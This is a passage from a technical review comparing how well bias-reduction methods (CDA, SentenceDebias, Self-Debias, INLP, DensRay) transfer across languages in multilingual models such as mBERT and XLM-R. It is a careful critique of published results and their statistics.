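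For SentenceDebias, German was the best source, mainly because it worked better than the others on French and German. Reusens and colleagues suspect that grammatical gender partly explains this, since French and German mark it throughout a sentence. But French was the worst source, so grammatical gender can't be a general advantage.

The advice to choose the source language carefully has held up better than the advice to choose a small source language. In the newer model that Peng and colleagues tested, English was again not always the best source, and the best source was often not the target language. Developers therefore have little guidance beyond trying several source languages. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, avoid the choice with a projection method that searches for bias directions in several languages jointly.

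### XLM-R from English into four other languages

Zhou and Lu chose XLM-R because it had a high bias score and a wide gap between English and the other languages. They debiased it in English only, using 514,084 Wikipedia articles, about a tenth of the total. For dropout debiasing, they switched off 20% of the network's hidden values and 15% of its attention weights at each step, the settings Meade and colleagues used for BERT. They then measured bias in English, Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian.

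Their measure was the NBS, which depends on the size of the gap between paired sentences, regardless of which one scores higher. The table gives the percentage change in NBS and, in brackets, that change as a share of the change in English.

| Target language | NBS before | CDA | Dropout debiasing | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.06 | −12.7% | −9.6% | −22.4% |
| Chinese | 50.79 | −5.3% (42%) | −2.7% (28%) | −38.0% (169%) |
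| Russian | 38.30 | −6.3% (50%) | −5.0% (52%) | −23.9% (106%) |
| Thai | 63.41 | −3.9% (30%) | −4.6% (48%) | −34.3% (153%) |
| Indonesian | 50.40 | −5.1% (40%) | −5.1% (54%) | −22.9% (102%) |

(The study's own formula would make a negative number an increase in bias, but its text leaves no doubt that these are reductions.)

The two fine-tuning methods had between 28% and 54% as much effect in the other languages as in English. SentenceDebias had at least as much effect in every other language as in English, and over one and a half times as much in Chinese and Thai.

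The share of the effect that carried over depends on whether we compare percentages or points, because the languages start from very different scores. CDA lowered the NBS by 4.7 points in English and by 2.4 to 2.7 points in each of the other four languages. In points, slightly more than half of the effect carried over, and the share was nearly the same in all four. Thai has the smallest percentage mainly because its NBS started so high.

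CDA's percentage reductions in bias are larger for languages with more text online. Russian makes up about 6% of a recent web archive, Chinese 4%, Indonesian 0.9% and Thai 0.4%, and the reductions follow that order. This agrees with *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), which found that a language's share of the pretraining data predicted transfer better than the similarity of sentences across languages did. But the order doesn't hold for dropout, which helped Indonesian most and Chinese least, or for CDA when the reductions are measured in points instead of percentages.

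CDA also left the other languages further behind English. The Thai score was 26 points above the English score before debiasing and almost 29 points above it afterwards. A developer who checks only the English score would overestimate how much the model had improved for speakers of other languages.

Zhou and Lu report no repeated runs, no margins of error and no control with ordinary text. Their test has 1,042 pairs, so chance in the choice of sentences matters less than it did for mBERT, but a difference like the one between 3.9% in Thai and 5.3% in Chinese may still be due to chance in the training. They describe word lists for gender, race and religion but none for nationality, the fourth kind of bias in their test, and they don't break the reductions down by kind.

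### What the two studies have in common, and what they don't

| | mBERT study | XLM-R study |
|---|---|---|
| Source languages | English, French, German, Dutch | English |
| Target languages | The same four | English, Chinese, Russian, Thai, Indonesian |
| Test | Three samples of 40 pairs, translated by people | 1,042 pairs, translated by Google Translate |
| Bias score | Distance of CrowS-Pairs from 50% | NBS |
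| Kinds of bias | Gender, race, religion | Gender, race, religion, nationality |
| Training runs | Three for CDA and dropout | Apparently one |

English is the only language in both studies. In English, CDA more than doubled mBERT's distance from the neutral score of 50% and cut XLM-R's NBS by an eighth. These two measures can give conflicting results for the same model, so the studies don't establish that CDA helps XLM-R and harms mBERT. Before debiasing, mBERT was almost neutral in English by its distance from 50%, yet its English NBS was 46.76, well above XLM-R's 37.06. (The NBS comes from the cased version of mBERT and the distance from the uncased one, but this is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.) mBERT apparently has strong preferences in individual pairs, and they go in each direction about equally often.

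The study doesn't report XLM-R's CrowS-Pairs percentage after CDA. That percentage might have stayed the same or got worse, because the NBS can fall without any change in which sentence of each pair gets the higher score.

The translations add another difference. One English pair in the mBERT test describes Greg or Cynthia as "a successful marijuana entrepreneur", but the German version describes Gregor or Magdalena only as a successful entrepreneur. Omitting marijuana removes or changes whatever stereotype the pair contained. Machine translation of a thousand sentences into Thai will have introduced other problems.

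In both studies, English SentenceDebias improved the results for every language other than English. Both also suggest that the fine-tuning methods transfer less reliably from English than SentenceDebias does. The studies disagree about whether English CDA helps other languages, and we can't tell from these two alone whether the cause is the model, the languages or the score. Repeating the XLM-R experiment on mBERT, with the same sentences and both scores, would help considerably in finding the cause.

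### Less bias, or flatter predictions?

Zhou and Lu think SentenceDebias worked so well because bias lies along similar directions in every language, so the English direction also fits Chinese or Thai. But removing part of every vector may instead have made XLM-R's predictions less definite, which would shrink the gaps between sentences whatever they were about.

Several details of the results fit this. The reductions in English, Russian and Indonesian are almost identical, at 22.4%, 23.9% and 22.9%. All the languages share one NBS divisor, the typical size of a sentence score. If debiasing made XLM-R worse at predicting words, sentence scores would grow in size. A 29% rise in the divisor would lower every language's NBS by 22%, even if no gap changed. This would only happen if the researchers recalculated the divisor after debiasing, and they don't say whether they did.

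The reductions also seem too large to come from gender alone. Gender pairs contribute about 21% of the Chinese NBS before debiasing, so removing every gender gap would lower it by only about 21%, but it fell by 38%. Gaps in the other kinds of bias must have shrunk a lot too, and about half of the pairs are about race. Meade and colleagues found that in RoBERTa, the English model whose design XLM-R follows, SentenceDebias lowered the gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 60.15% to 52.11% but raised the race score from 63.57% to 65.12%. Flatter predictions would shrink the gaps without changing the preference, although a real but incomplete weakening of racial stereotypes would look the same.

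Results on how well models predict text after SentenceDebias are mixed. Meade and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It hardly changed for English BERT (4.47 before and 4.48 after), but rose from 30 to 65 for GPT-2, a text generator. On StereoSet, RoBERTa scored a sensible word higher than an unrelated one 88.9% of the time both before and after gender debiasing. This offers some reassurance, but the percentage would also stay the same if the predictions became uniformly flatter, because the sensible word would still score higher.

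Flattening is a poor explanation for the mBERT results. A CrowS-Pairs percentage changes only when the model switches which sentence in a pair it prefers, and flattening every prediction equally doesn't cause that. General damage to the model could switch preferences roughly at random, but then the race scores should have moved towards 50% along with the gender scores. In German, gender went to almost exactly 50% while race stayed at 57% or more. SentenceDebias evidently removed something specific to gender from mBERT, even when the direction came from another language. Nobody tested whether the model can still use gender where German grammar requires it.

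Three simple checks would show what happened in XLM-R. One is to measure perplexity in each language before and after debiasing. Another is to subtract a random direction instead of v, much as Ahn and Oh tried a random alignment, and see how far the NBS falls. The third is to score pairs with a harmless difference, such as Tuesday and Thursday. If the score gaps for these pairs also shrink by 22%, the method's effect isn't specific to bias.

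Peng and colleagues got less encouraging results when they applied SentenceDebias to Aya Expanse, a newer multilingual text generator with eight billion parameters, using the sentences from the mBERT study. With English as the source, the distance from neutrality fell from 14.17 to 11.39 in English and from 16.94 to 16.11 in French. It rose slightly in German, from 11.39 to 11.67, and didn't change in Dutch. In XLM-R, by contrast, the other languages improved at least as much as English.

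They got much better results by first converting the vectors into a smaller shared space, trained on translated TED talks so that sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors. SentenceDebias in that space lowered the German score to 6.94 and the Dutch score from 16.1 to 7.78. The conversion compresses each vector to 128 numbers and then expands it, which loses information. They don't report scores for vectors that were converted but not debiased, so flattening or general damage could explain some of the improvement here too. Accuracy on three English tasks changed by at most 1.3%, but they don't report accuracy for German or Dutch.

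*Mind the Gap* (2026), which studied text generators, also found that debiasing methods trained in English don't reliably carry over to other languages, and that training a model on preferred answers can improve it in some languages at the expense of others.

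## Fine-tuning on debiased text in several languages at once

If English text alone does little for German or Tamil, an alternative is to debias in several languages together. In *Multiple-Debias*, researchers fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on counterfactual Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, then measured the remaining bias in every language except English. They conclude that multilingual debiasing works better than monolingual debiasing, but their averages for fine-tuning support this only for mBERT, which still ended up about as biased as it had started.

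### Five Wikipedias and a prompt

The procedure combines CDA with Self-Debias, the prompting method that had failed in the Indian languages:

1. The researchers translated an English list of words for gender, race and religion with DeepL, a machine translation service. They checked the Chinese and German lists by hand and mention no such check for Spanish or Japanese.
2. They took Wikipedia text in the five languages, on average 26.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and merged it.
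3. A program swapped the listed words, such as "he" and "she", "Jewish" and "Christian", or "Afrikanisch" and "Europäisch".
4. mBERT and XLM-R Base went through the resulting text twice. The researchers call this multilingual CDA, or MCDA.
5. At test time, Self-Debias adjusted the models' predictions, using a prompt in the language of the test.

Vashishtha and colleagues swapped words in English and then translated the text. Here the researchers swap words directly in the original German and Spanish text, where other words have to agree with the swapped one. Replacing "actor" with "actriz" in "el actor famoso" gives "el actriz famoso", which leaves the article and the adjective masculine. The researchers describe no step that corrects this. Chinese and Japanese don't have this kind of agreement, so swaps in those languages should produce fewer grammatical errors.

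For the test, they translated CrowS-Pairs with DeepL and reported each score as a distance from 50%. The distance hides the direction of the bias, so the results below cannot show overcorrection.

### How Self-Debias changes a prediction

Self-Debias compares the model's predictions with and without a prompt that invites discrimination. For every candidate word w, it computes

Δ(w) = p(w | sentence) − p(w | prompt + sentence)

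A negative Δ means that the prompt made the word more likely. In that case, the program multiplies the word's ordinary probability by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the correction. It doesn't correct any other words. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, which introduced the method, used λ = 50 on CrowS-Pairs. Suppose a model gives "his" a probability of 0.30 and "her" 0.20, and the prompt changes these to 0.34 and 0.18. Δ for "his" is −0.04, so the multiplier is e^−2 ≈ 0.14, and the probability of "his" falls from 0.30 to 0.04. "Her" stays at 0.20. This turns a mild preference for "his" into a five-to-one preference for "her", so a small change in probability caused by the prompt can lead to overcorrection.

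Meade and colleagues point out that Self-Debias can't reduce bias in a classifier built on the model, because it leaves the model's vectors unchanged. Only the fine-tuning could do that, so it makes sense to look at the two stages separately.

### The unnamed baseline

The researchers compare MCDA with "monolingual" CDA but don't say which language the monolingual version used. It was most likely English, because they follow the training set-up of Xie and Lukasiewicz, who used English Wikipedia, and they present MCDA as an extension of the existing method to more languages. But "monolingual" could also mean they trained on German for the German test and on Japanese for the Japanese test.

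If the baseline was trained only on English, its scores in other languages measure zero-shot debiasing. MCDA could then do better in German simply because its training included German, even if Spanish and Chinese didn't help. If the baseline was trained on the target language, the comparison wouldn't measure transfer from English, but it would better test whether languages help each other.

They don't give the amount of text used for the baseline either. If it was trained on only one language's share, it had a fifth as much text as MCDA, and the extra text could explain an improvement, as it could for Vashishtha and colleagues' mixture of six Indian languages. The right comparison would have been a model trained on the target language alone, with as much text as the whole mixture.

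### Better than CDA, but better than nothing?

These are the distances from neutrality, averaged over the four test languages:

| Model and kind of bias | No debiasing | CDA | MCDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, gender | 4.71 | 9.97 | 4.85 |
| mBERT, race | 7.02 | 9.04 | 7.16 |
| mBERT, religion | 16.08 | 19.26 | 15.05 |
| XLM-R, gender | 6.96 | 3.20 | 4.73 |
| XLM-R, race | 7.84 | 10.76 | 12.31 |
| XLM-R, religion | 15.64 | 10.42 | 11.50 |

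In mBERT, MCDA beat CDA on all three averages, mainly because it avoided the damage that CDA caused. Compared with no debiasing, though, MCDA raised the gender and race averages by 0.14 points each and lowered the religion average by one point.

Much of that damage comes from a few scores. CDA raised mBERT's Spanish gender distance from 4.26 to 22.81, which accounts for almost 90% of the increase in the gender average. Without Spanish, the average would have risen from 4.85 to 5.68 with CDA and to 5.21 with MCDA, a very small difference.

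In XLM-R, CDA had a better average than MCDA for all three kinds of bias. Both methods reduced the gender and religion averages but worsened the race average. The individual scores follow the same pattern across the two models, with MCDA closer to neutral than CDA in nine of 12 cases for mBERT and five of 12 for XLM-R.

If the baseline was English, English CDA reduced XLM-R's gender and religion averages in other languages and worsened all three of mBERT's. That would agree with the Indian results, where English-only CDA also helped XLM-R but not mBERT.

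The researchers repeated the gender test with MBE, which compares male and female sentences from translated texts. In mBERT, nearly every method reduced bias in Chinese and Japanese, and MCDA was more consistent than CDA in German and Spanish. XLM-R was already close to neutral on this test, and after fine-tuning its results were unstable in Chinese and German and poor in Spanish and Japanese. So on MBE, too, multilingual text worked better only for mBERT.

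### The eight scores with clear bias

The averages include many scores that started close to neutral. Only eight of the 24 pass Peng and colleagues' threshold for clear bias, 12.5 points from neutral, and they give a different picture:

| Score | No debiasing | CDA | MCDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, Chinese, race | 15.00 | 1.67 | 10.00 |
| mBERT, German, religion | 19.17 | 22.50 | 17.71 |
| mBERT, Chinese, religion | 18.65 | 22.07 | 16.57 |
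| mBERT, Spanish, religion | 22.33 | 23.21 | 22.55 |
| XLM-R, German, race | 16.37 | 15.56 | 8.01 |
| XLM-R, German, religion | 21.67 | 16.67 | 11.88 |
| XLM-R, Chinese, religion | 22.03 | 16.94 | 6.54 |
| XLM-R, Spanish, religion | 17.22 | 4.66 | 14.05 |

MCDA did better than CDA in six of the eight. For XLM-R, the average distance fell from 19.3 points to 13.5 with CDA and to 10.1 with MCDA, the reverse of the ranking in the full averages. This is the best evidence in the study for multilingual text. (Some of the eight were probably high by chance, which makes both methods look better than they are, but it shouldn't favour one over the other.)

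CDA still has better full averages than MCDA on XLM-R because MCDA moved several nearly neutral scores far from neutral. The distance from neutral rose from 1.62 to 13.54 for Japanese religion, from 3.33 to 15.63 for Japanese race, and from 0 to 15.21 for Chinese race. One explanation is that MCDA reduces stereotyping strongly, which helps where the bias is large but overshoots where it is small. The raw percentages would show whether this is right. Without them, it is just as possible that XLM-R became more stereotyped in Japanese.

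### Prompting and fine-tuning, separately

The full Multiple-Debias procedure combines MCDA with translated Self-Debias prompts. The researchers tried it with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and with three kinds of small module. The "prompts only" columns show models without fine-tuning, and the overall rows are averages over the three kinds of bias.

| Model and kind of bias | Monolingual prompts only | Translated prompts only | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
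|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, gender | 5.81 | 2.64 | 2.66 | 3.85 | 2.24 | 3.06 |
| mBERT, race | 7.44 | 6.39 | 5.32 | 7.44 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| mBERT, religion | 7.05 | 10.80 | 14.18 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 17.54 |
| mBERT, overall | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| XLM-R, gender | 3.85 | 4.59 | 2.49 | 2.02 | 5.70 | 4.58 |
| XLM-R, race | 5.33 | 8.02 | 12.43 | 7.42 | 5.93 | 10.14 |
| XLM-R, religion | 12.74 | 13.34 | 5.19 | 7.68 | 9.74 | 5.98 |
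| XLM-R, overall | 7.3 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

In mBERT, prompts alone lowered the overall distance from 9.3 to 6.6 or 6.8 points, and every version that added fine-tuning was worse. Almost all of the loss was in religion, where fine-tuning undid much of the improvement from the prompts.

With XLM-R, by contrast, adding fine-tuning to the translated prompts lowered the overall distance from 8.7 to between 5.7 and 7.1. Religion again accounts for most of the change, which this time is an improvement.

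Word swaps had already increased religious bias in English BERT. When Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned it on text with swapped religious words, its CrowS-Pairs score for religion rose from 62.86% to 65.33% with full fine-tuning, 68.00% with adapters, 72.76% with prefix tuning and 83.05% with prompt tuning. These are averages over five runs. They think this is partly because the word lists for religion and race are shorter than the gender list and contain more ambiguous words. mBERT's poor religion scores may therefore not be a failure of transfer. But poor word lists can't fully explain them, since XLM-R improved on religion with lists of the same kind.

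Translating the prompt reduced mBERT's gender bias and slightly increased XLM-R's, the same pattern that Vashishtha and colleagues found with DisCo. For religion, the monolingual prompt worked better in both models. (Its language isn't stated either, but it is presumably English, since the researchers describe the other prompts as translations from English.)

Self-Debias can also make predictions worse. On English BERT, Xie and Lukasiewicz found that the gender prompt raised pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that predict hidden words, from 5.17 to 7.07. Full fine-tuning on gender-swapped text raised it only to 5.52, and adapters lowered it to 4.93. The Multiple-Debias experiments did not include a measure of prediction quality like this, so it is unclear how much of the prompts' success came from a general loss of accuracy.

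### All the weights or a small module

Prompt tuning sounds like Self-Debias but is a form of training. Self-Debias uses a readable sentence, whereas prompt tuning puts a few trainable vectors P in front of the vectors X of the input text:

[P; X]

Training adjusts only P. With 16 vectors of 768 numbers each, as in Xie and Lukasiewicz's gender experiments, that makes 12,288 trainable numbers. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors inside every layer, to both the "keys" and the "values" that the model uses to decide which words to attend to and what to take from them. In a 12-layer model, this comes to

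16 × 768 × 2 × 12 = 294,912

trainable numbers, about as many as in the adapters.

Small modules such as adapters may do well across languages. *How to Tune a Multilingual Encoder Model for Germanic Languages* (2025) cites earlier evidence that adapters transfer between languages better than full fine-tuning, probably because they overfit less to the source language. That advantage should matter most in zero-shot debiasing and less here, where the training text included every test language.

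The Guangzhou researchers conclude that small modules significantly improve multilingual debiasing. They base this on MBE, where versions with small modules beat full fine-tuning in every language except Japanese for mBERT and every language except German for XLM-R. This comparison slightly favors the modules, because any of three kinds of module could beat the one kind of full fine-tuning.

The CrowS-Pairs results differ. Full fine-tuning had the lowest average of the four methods in three of six cases and the second lowest in two more. It came last only for race in XLM-R, where it did badly, with an average of 12.43. Overall, it was the best of the four for mBERT and adapters were the best for XLM-R, so no small module was reliably better than full fine-tuning.

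The researchers also recommend prompt tuning as the most stable choice, because it was the only version of the full procedure that beat the original model on all six averages. But its margin on mBERT's religion average was 0.22 points, or about one sentence pair in one language. Translated prompts without any fine-tuning fell short only on XLM-R's race average, by less than one pair.

In Xie and Lukasiewicz's experiments on English BERT, training small modules took 12 to 17 gigabytes of memory and four to five hours, compared with 19 gigabytes and six hours for full fine-tuning.

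### Steps of 0.83 points

Many of the published distances are multiples of 0.83, such as 0.83, 1.67, 2.50 and 3.33. That is the step you get when one pair out of 120 changes sides:

100 / 120 = 0.83

The full CrowS-Pairs has 516 race pairs, which would give steps of 0.19. The test therefore seems to have used about 120 pairs for each kind of bias, which matches the three samples of 40 that Reusens and colleagues translated. Scores for some languages don't fit the pattern exactly, perhaps because a few pairs became unusable in translation.

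With 120 pairs, random choice would give an average distance of about 3.6 points, so a difference between gender averages such as 2.24 and 2.66 means very little.

The MCDA scores vary in smaller steps. In Chinese, the gender distances are 2.71 for mBERT and 3.96 for XLM-R, or 3.25 and 4.75 steps of 0.83. Averaging four results could produce these quarter steps. The study compares four ways of tuning, so each figure may be an average across them, but the researchers don't say. If so, the MCDA column mixes full fine-tuning with three kinds of small module, and the CDA column apparently doesn't, which would be another reason not to read much into small differences between the two.

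Each model was also trained only once, with the random seed set to 42. In Xie and Lukasiewicz's repeated runs on English BERT, the standard deviation for race and religion was 2.7 to 3.6 points with full fine-tuning and 4.2 to 4.3 points with adapters. Most of the gaps between CDA and MCDA are smaller than these standard deviations. Averaging over four languages removes only some of this noise.

### Pooling languages in other experiments

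*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) compared English-only and multilingual counterfactual data against a baseline. Multilingual data gave higher accuracy, and when the examples were translated, the gain was largest in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, which have fewer resources. But the study measured performance on classification tasks, not social bias. The multilingual data also included the target languages, so the gain may not come from combining languages.

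Shao and colleagues included the comparison that Multiple-Debias lacks, although they used a projection method instead of fine-tuning. They removed gender directions from mBERT's vectors and trained a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier was right.

Averaged over English, German and French, the gap was originally 21.9 points. It fell to 20.1 when the directions came from the target language alone and to 19.5 when they came from all three languages. Only German benefited from the added languages, while in English and French the target language alone gave a very slightly smaller gap.

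They also fine-tuned on only the two languages other than the target. The average gap was then 21.2 points, compared with 21.1 when they used just one of those languages, so adding the second did not help.

On a second task, detecting hate speech in tweets, pooling five languages had much larger effects in both directions. It reduced the gap between white and non-white authors in Polish from 6.2 points to zero, but increased it in Portuguese from 1.0 to 12.3. Portuguese had the least training data of the five, about 800 tweets.

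## Why removing gender in one language leaves it in another

mBERT processes every language with the same weights, so one might expect that removing gender from its English vectors would remove it from the Spanish ones too. It mostly doesn't. mBERT's vectors carry gender along many directions, and only the strongest few are similar in different languages. The evidence for this comes from projection methods, which are easier to study than fine-tuning because researchers know exactly which directions they have removed.

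### One direction after another

SentenceDebias usually removes one direction or a few. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed for English, keeps looking for more:

1. The researchers take the vectors of many texts and label each text as being about a man or a woman.
2. They train a linear classifier to guess the label. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and guesses "man" if the total is above some threshold. The weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction w.
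3. They remove this direction from every vector x as in SentenceDebias, which gives x − (x · w) w. The classifier's total is now the same for every text, so it has become useless.
4. They train a new classifier on what is left and repeat the procedure until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the result after n rounds is

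x′ = x − (x · w₁) w₁ − (x · w₂) w₂ − … − (x · wₙ) wₙ

(The "nullspace" in the name is the set of vectors for which a classifier's weighted sum is zero.)

Here is an invented example with four texts and three numbers per vector:

| Text | Original vector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | (1, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Female nurse | (−1, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
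| Male lawyer | (1, 4, −5) | (0, 4, −5) | (0, 0, −5) |
| Female lawyer | (−1, −4, −5) | (0, −4, −5) | (0, 0, −5) |

The first number is positive for both men and negative for both women. A support vector machine, a common linear classifier, picks the direction w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and gets all four right. Removing w₁ sets the first number to zero, but the two lawyers still differ in the second number. The next classifier therefore picks w₂ = (0, 1, 0) and gets three of the four right, because the two nurses now have the same vector and so receive the same label. After round 2, the man and the woman in each profession have the same vector, and the third number still shows the profession.

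Real vectors need many more rounds. On English word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35, which lowered a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. They also compared removing ten directions found by INLP with removing ten chosen by hand from pairs like "he" and "she". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with the INLP directions but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked ones, which had missed much of the gender information.

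INLP removes only the gender information that a linear classifier can detect. After all 35 rounds, a small neural network could still recover a word's gender 85.0% of the time.

### Spanish directions in English biographies

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, used INLP to study how mBERT represents gender in English, French and Spanish. They collected short biographies from the web, about 256,000 in English, 43,000 in French and 47,000 in Spanish, which are not translations across languages. They labeled gender using names and pronouns, and represented each biography as the average of mBERT's last-layer vectors for its word pieces.

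The researchers first trained a linear gender classifier in one language and used it unchanged in the others. The table shows how often it was right.

| Language of the biographies | Always guessing "man" | Classifier trained on English | Trained on French | Trained on Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| French | 71.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Spanish | 72.6% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

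The classifiers carry over between languages very well. One trained only on Spanish biographies got 97.3% of the English ones right, two points less than the classifier trained on English.

Next, Gonen and colleagues ran 100 rounds of INLP in one language, removed the resulting directions from the vectors of every language, and measured how well a classifier could predict gender within each language. They evidently trained a new classifier after the removal, because they explain its success by the directions that remained.

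| Language of the biographies | Before removal | English directions removed | French directions removed | Spanish directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% |

Removing a language's own directions brought accuracy down to the level of always guessing "man", but removing another language's had very little effect. English accuracy fell to 53.7% without the English directions but was still 98.1% without the Spanish ones.

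Gonen and colleagues write that removal across languages had virtually no effect. That fairly describes the English results, but is a bit strong for the Spanish ones. Before any removal, the Spanish classifier was only 13.2 points better than guessing. Removing the English directions reduced that margin by 2.9 points, or 22%. Removing the Spanish directions reduced the English classifier's margin of 45.6 points by 1.2 points, or less than 3%.

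They also trained classifiers to predict each person's profession. Removing a language's own gender directions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in English, 4.8 in French and 6.0 in Spanish, but removing another language's directions never lowered it by more than 0.7. Gender and profession are correlated, so removing gender information should make professions a little harder to predict. Such a small drop is further evidence that removing another language's directions took out little gender information.

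None of this measures stereotyping. If a biography calls someone "she", a good model should represent that. Gonen and colleagues stress that they used INLP for analysis, not debiasing.

### Three similar directions and 97 others

A gender classifier can work in another language even when removing gender does not. To see why, Gonen and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each of the 100 English directions and each of the 100 French ones. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

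Among the 10,000 pairs of English and French directions, the three highest cosines were 0.78 for the first direction in each language, 0.60 for the second, and 0.45 for the third. INLP usually finds the most informative directions first, so the directions most similar in both languages are also the ones that predict gender best. The average cosine over all pairs, ignoring the sign, was 0.037. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.029, so most of the English and French directions are about as unrelated as random ones.

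A classifier can predict gender in another language from one good shared direction, but removing gender completely requires removing every direction that encodes it. In the example of the nurses and lawyers, suppose each vector has a fourth number, which is always 0 in English, and French uses it where English uses the second. The male French lawyer is then (1, 0, −5, 4) and the female one (−1, 0, −5, −4). The English classifier, which uses only the first number, classifies both correctly. But removing the two English directions leaves (0, 0, −5, 4) and (0, 0, −5, −4), which a new classifier can easily distinguish by the fourth number.

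Even the shared directions are only similar. If a French and an English direction have a cosine of c, removing the French one removes a share c² of the English one's squared length. That share is 60% for the first pair, 36% for the second and 21% for the third, so removing the first French direction still leaves about 40% of the squared length of its English counterpart.

Another experiment confirmed that the overlap is partial. Gonen and colleagues reduced the English vectors to their gender directions, removed the French gender directions from these and measured how much variation was left. For all three pairs of languages, removing the other language's gender directions eliminated more variation than removing random directions, but not all of it.

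The number of directions removed depends partly on the method. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the English word-vector experiments with a single projection, which removed the direction between the average male vector and the average female vector. This prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as many rounds of INLP did, and it changed the other relationships between words less. In the original example, the averages are (1, 2, 0) for the men and (−1, −2, 0) for the women. Removing the direction between them makes the averages equal in one step, whereas INLP took two.

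Some of the 97 less similar directions may therefore be by-products of INLP's search rather than separate ways mBERT represents gender in French. This doesn't affect the accuracies in the tables. English gender was still easy to predict after INLP removed all 100 Spanish directions.

### An English direction in Chinese

Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, used only English text to find gender directions in mBERT. Removing these directions made the model's predictions in Chinese less skewed towards men.

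Their method, DensRay, comes from Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*. It looks for a direction along which words of different genders are far apart and words of the same gender are close together. For two words, let d be the difference between their vectors. DensRay finds the direction q, of length 1, that maximises

a × Σ (q · d)² over pairs of different gender − b × Σ (q · d)² over pairs of the same gender

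The weights a and b balance the two sums. Finding the main eigenvector of a matrix, a standard calculation, gives the exact answer without training a classifier.

The second sum keeps the method from choosing a direction that encodes something other than gender. In the original nurse and lawyer example, the third number varies most, so a method that removed the direction of greatest variation would remove profession. DensRay penalizes a direction for differences between people of the same gender, so the direction it finds doesn't involve the third number.

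Liang, Dufter and Schütze applied this to the uncased version of mBERT:

1. They took 23 male and 23 female English words, such as "father" and "sister", and collected Wikipedia sentences that contain them.
2. They computed a separate gender direction for each of mBERT's layers.
3. They removed that direction in every layer while the model processed a text.
4. They tested the model on sentences of the form "___ is a dancer", with 320 occupations in English and 302 in Chinese.

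Chinese suits this test because its occupation names don't mark gender, but "he" and "she" are written with different characters. The score is the average absolute value of log p(he) − log p(she).

| | English, before | English, after | Chinese, before | Chinese, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.66 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Average probability of "he" | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Average probability of "she" | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

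In Chinese sentences, the likelier pronoun was typically 4.0 times as probable as the other before debiasing and 3.4 times as probable afterwards. The gap fell by 12% in Chinese and 20% in English, so roughly half of the effect carried over. The choice of occupations is unlikely to explain the Chinese change, which is nearly three standard errors even if we ignore that the same sentences were used before and after debiasing.

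The improvement is small, though, and weak transfer is only part of the reason. The same method cut the gap from 1.98 to 0.36 on the English-only BERT, but it did much less on mBERT, even in English.

In Chinese, the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank also both fell, from a total of 0.31 to 0.17. In English BERT, the total hardly changed (0.85 before and 0.86 after). The smaller gap in Chinese could therefore partly come from damage to mBERT's predictions. Liang, Dufter and Schütze didn't try removing random directions, which would have helped to separate the effect of this damage from that of removing gender.

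### Less skewed is not the same as erased

If we accept the Chinese result, it is still compatible with what Gonen and colleagues found, because reducing a skew is a weaker demand than erasing information. Suppose that the vector for a Chinese sentence about a lawyer leans towards "man" by 1 unit along a direction shared with English and by 1 unit along a direction found only in Chinese. Suppose also that mBERT's output layer turns these into

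log p(he) − log p(she) = 0.5 × shared lean + 0.9 × Chinese lean

The result is 1.4, which makes "he" about four times as probable as "she". Removing the shared direction lowers it to 0.9, which makes "he" about 2.5 times as probable. For an occupation that leans towards "woman" by the same amounts, the result goes from −1.4 to −0.9. The predictions are less skewed, but a new classifier could still separate the two occupations perfectly by using the Chinese direction.

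The tests also differ in which parts of the model can adapt. The Chinese experiment kept the output layer fixed, so it couldn't compensate for the missing direction. Gonen and colleagues trained a new classifier, which could use whatever gender information was left. Their test is closer to what happens when a developer fine-tunes a debiased mBERT for a task, since that also involves training a new classifier on its vectors.

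A result from English BERT supports this explanation. Liang, Dufter and Schütze found that removing more than one DensRay direction harmed the model without further improving the pronoun gap. In *Null It Out*, by contrast, removing each further direction made gender harder to recover. So a single strong direction may matter most for predictions, even when many weaker ones remain for a classifier to find. That would also fit the earlier result that SentenceDebias, using a direction from another language, brought mBERT's German gender score close to neutral.

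The two tests also used different languages and sentences. Nobody has run both on mBERT in the same language, and a biography with pronouns and a first name gives a classifier far more clues than "___ is a lawyer".

### Removing gender from several languages together

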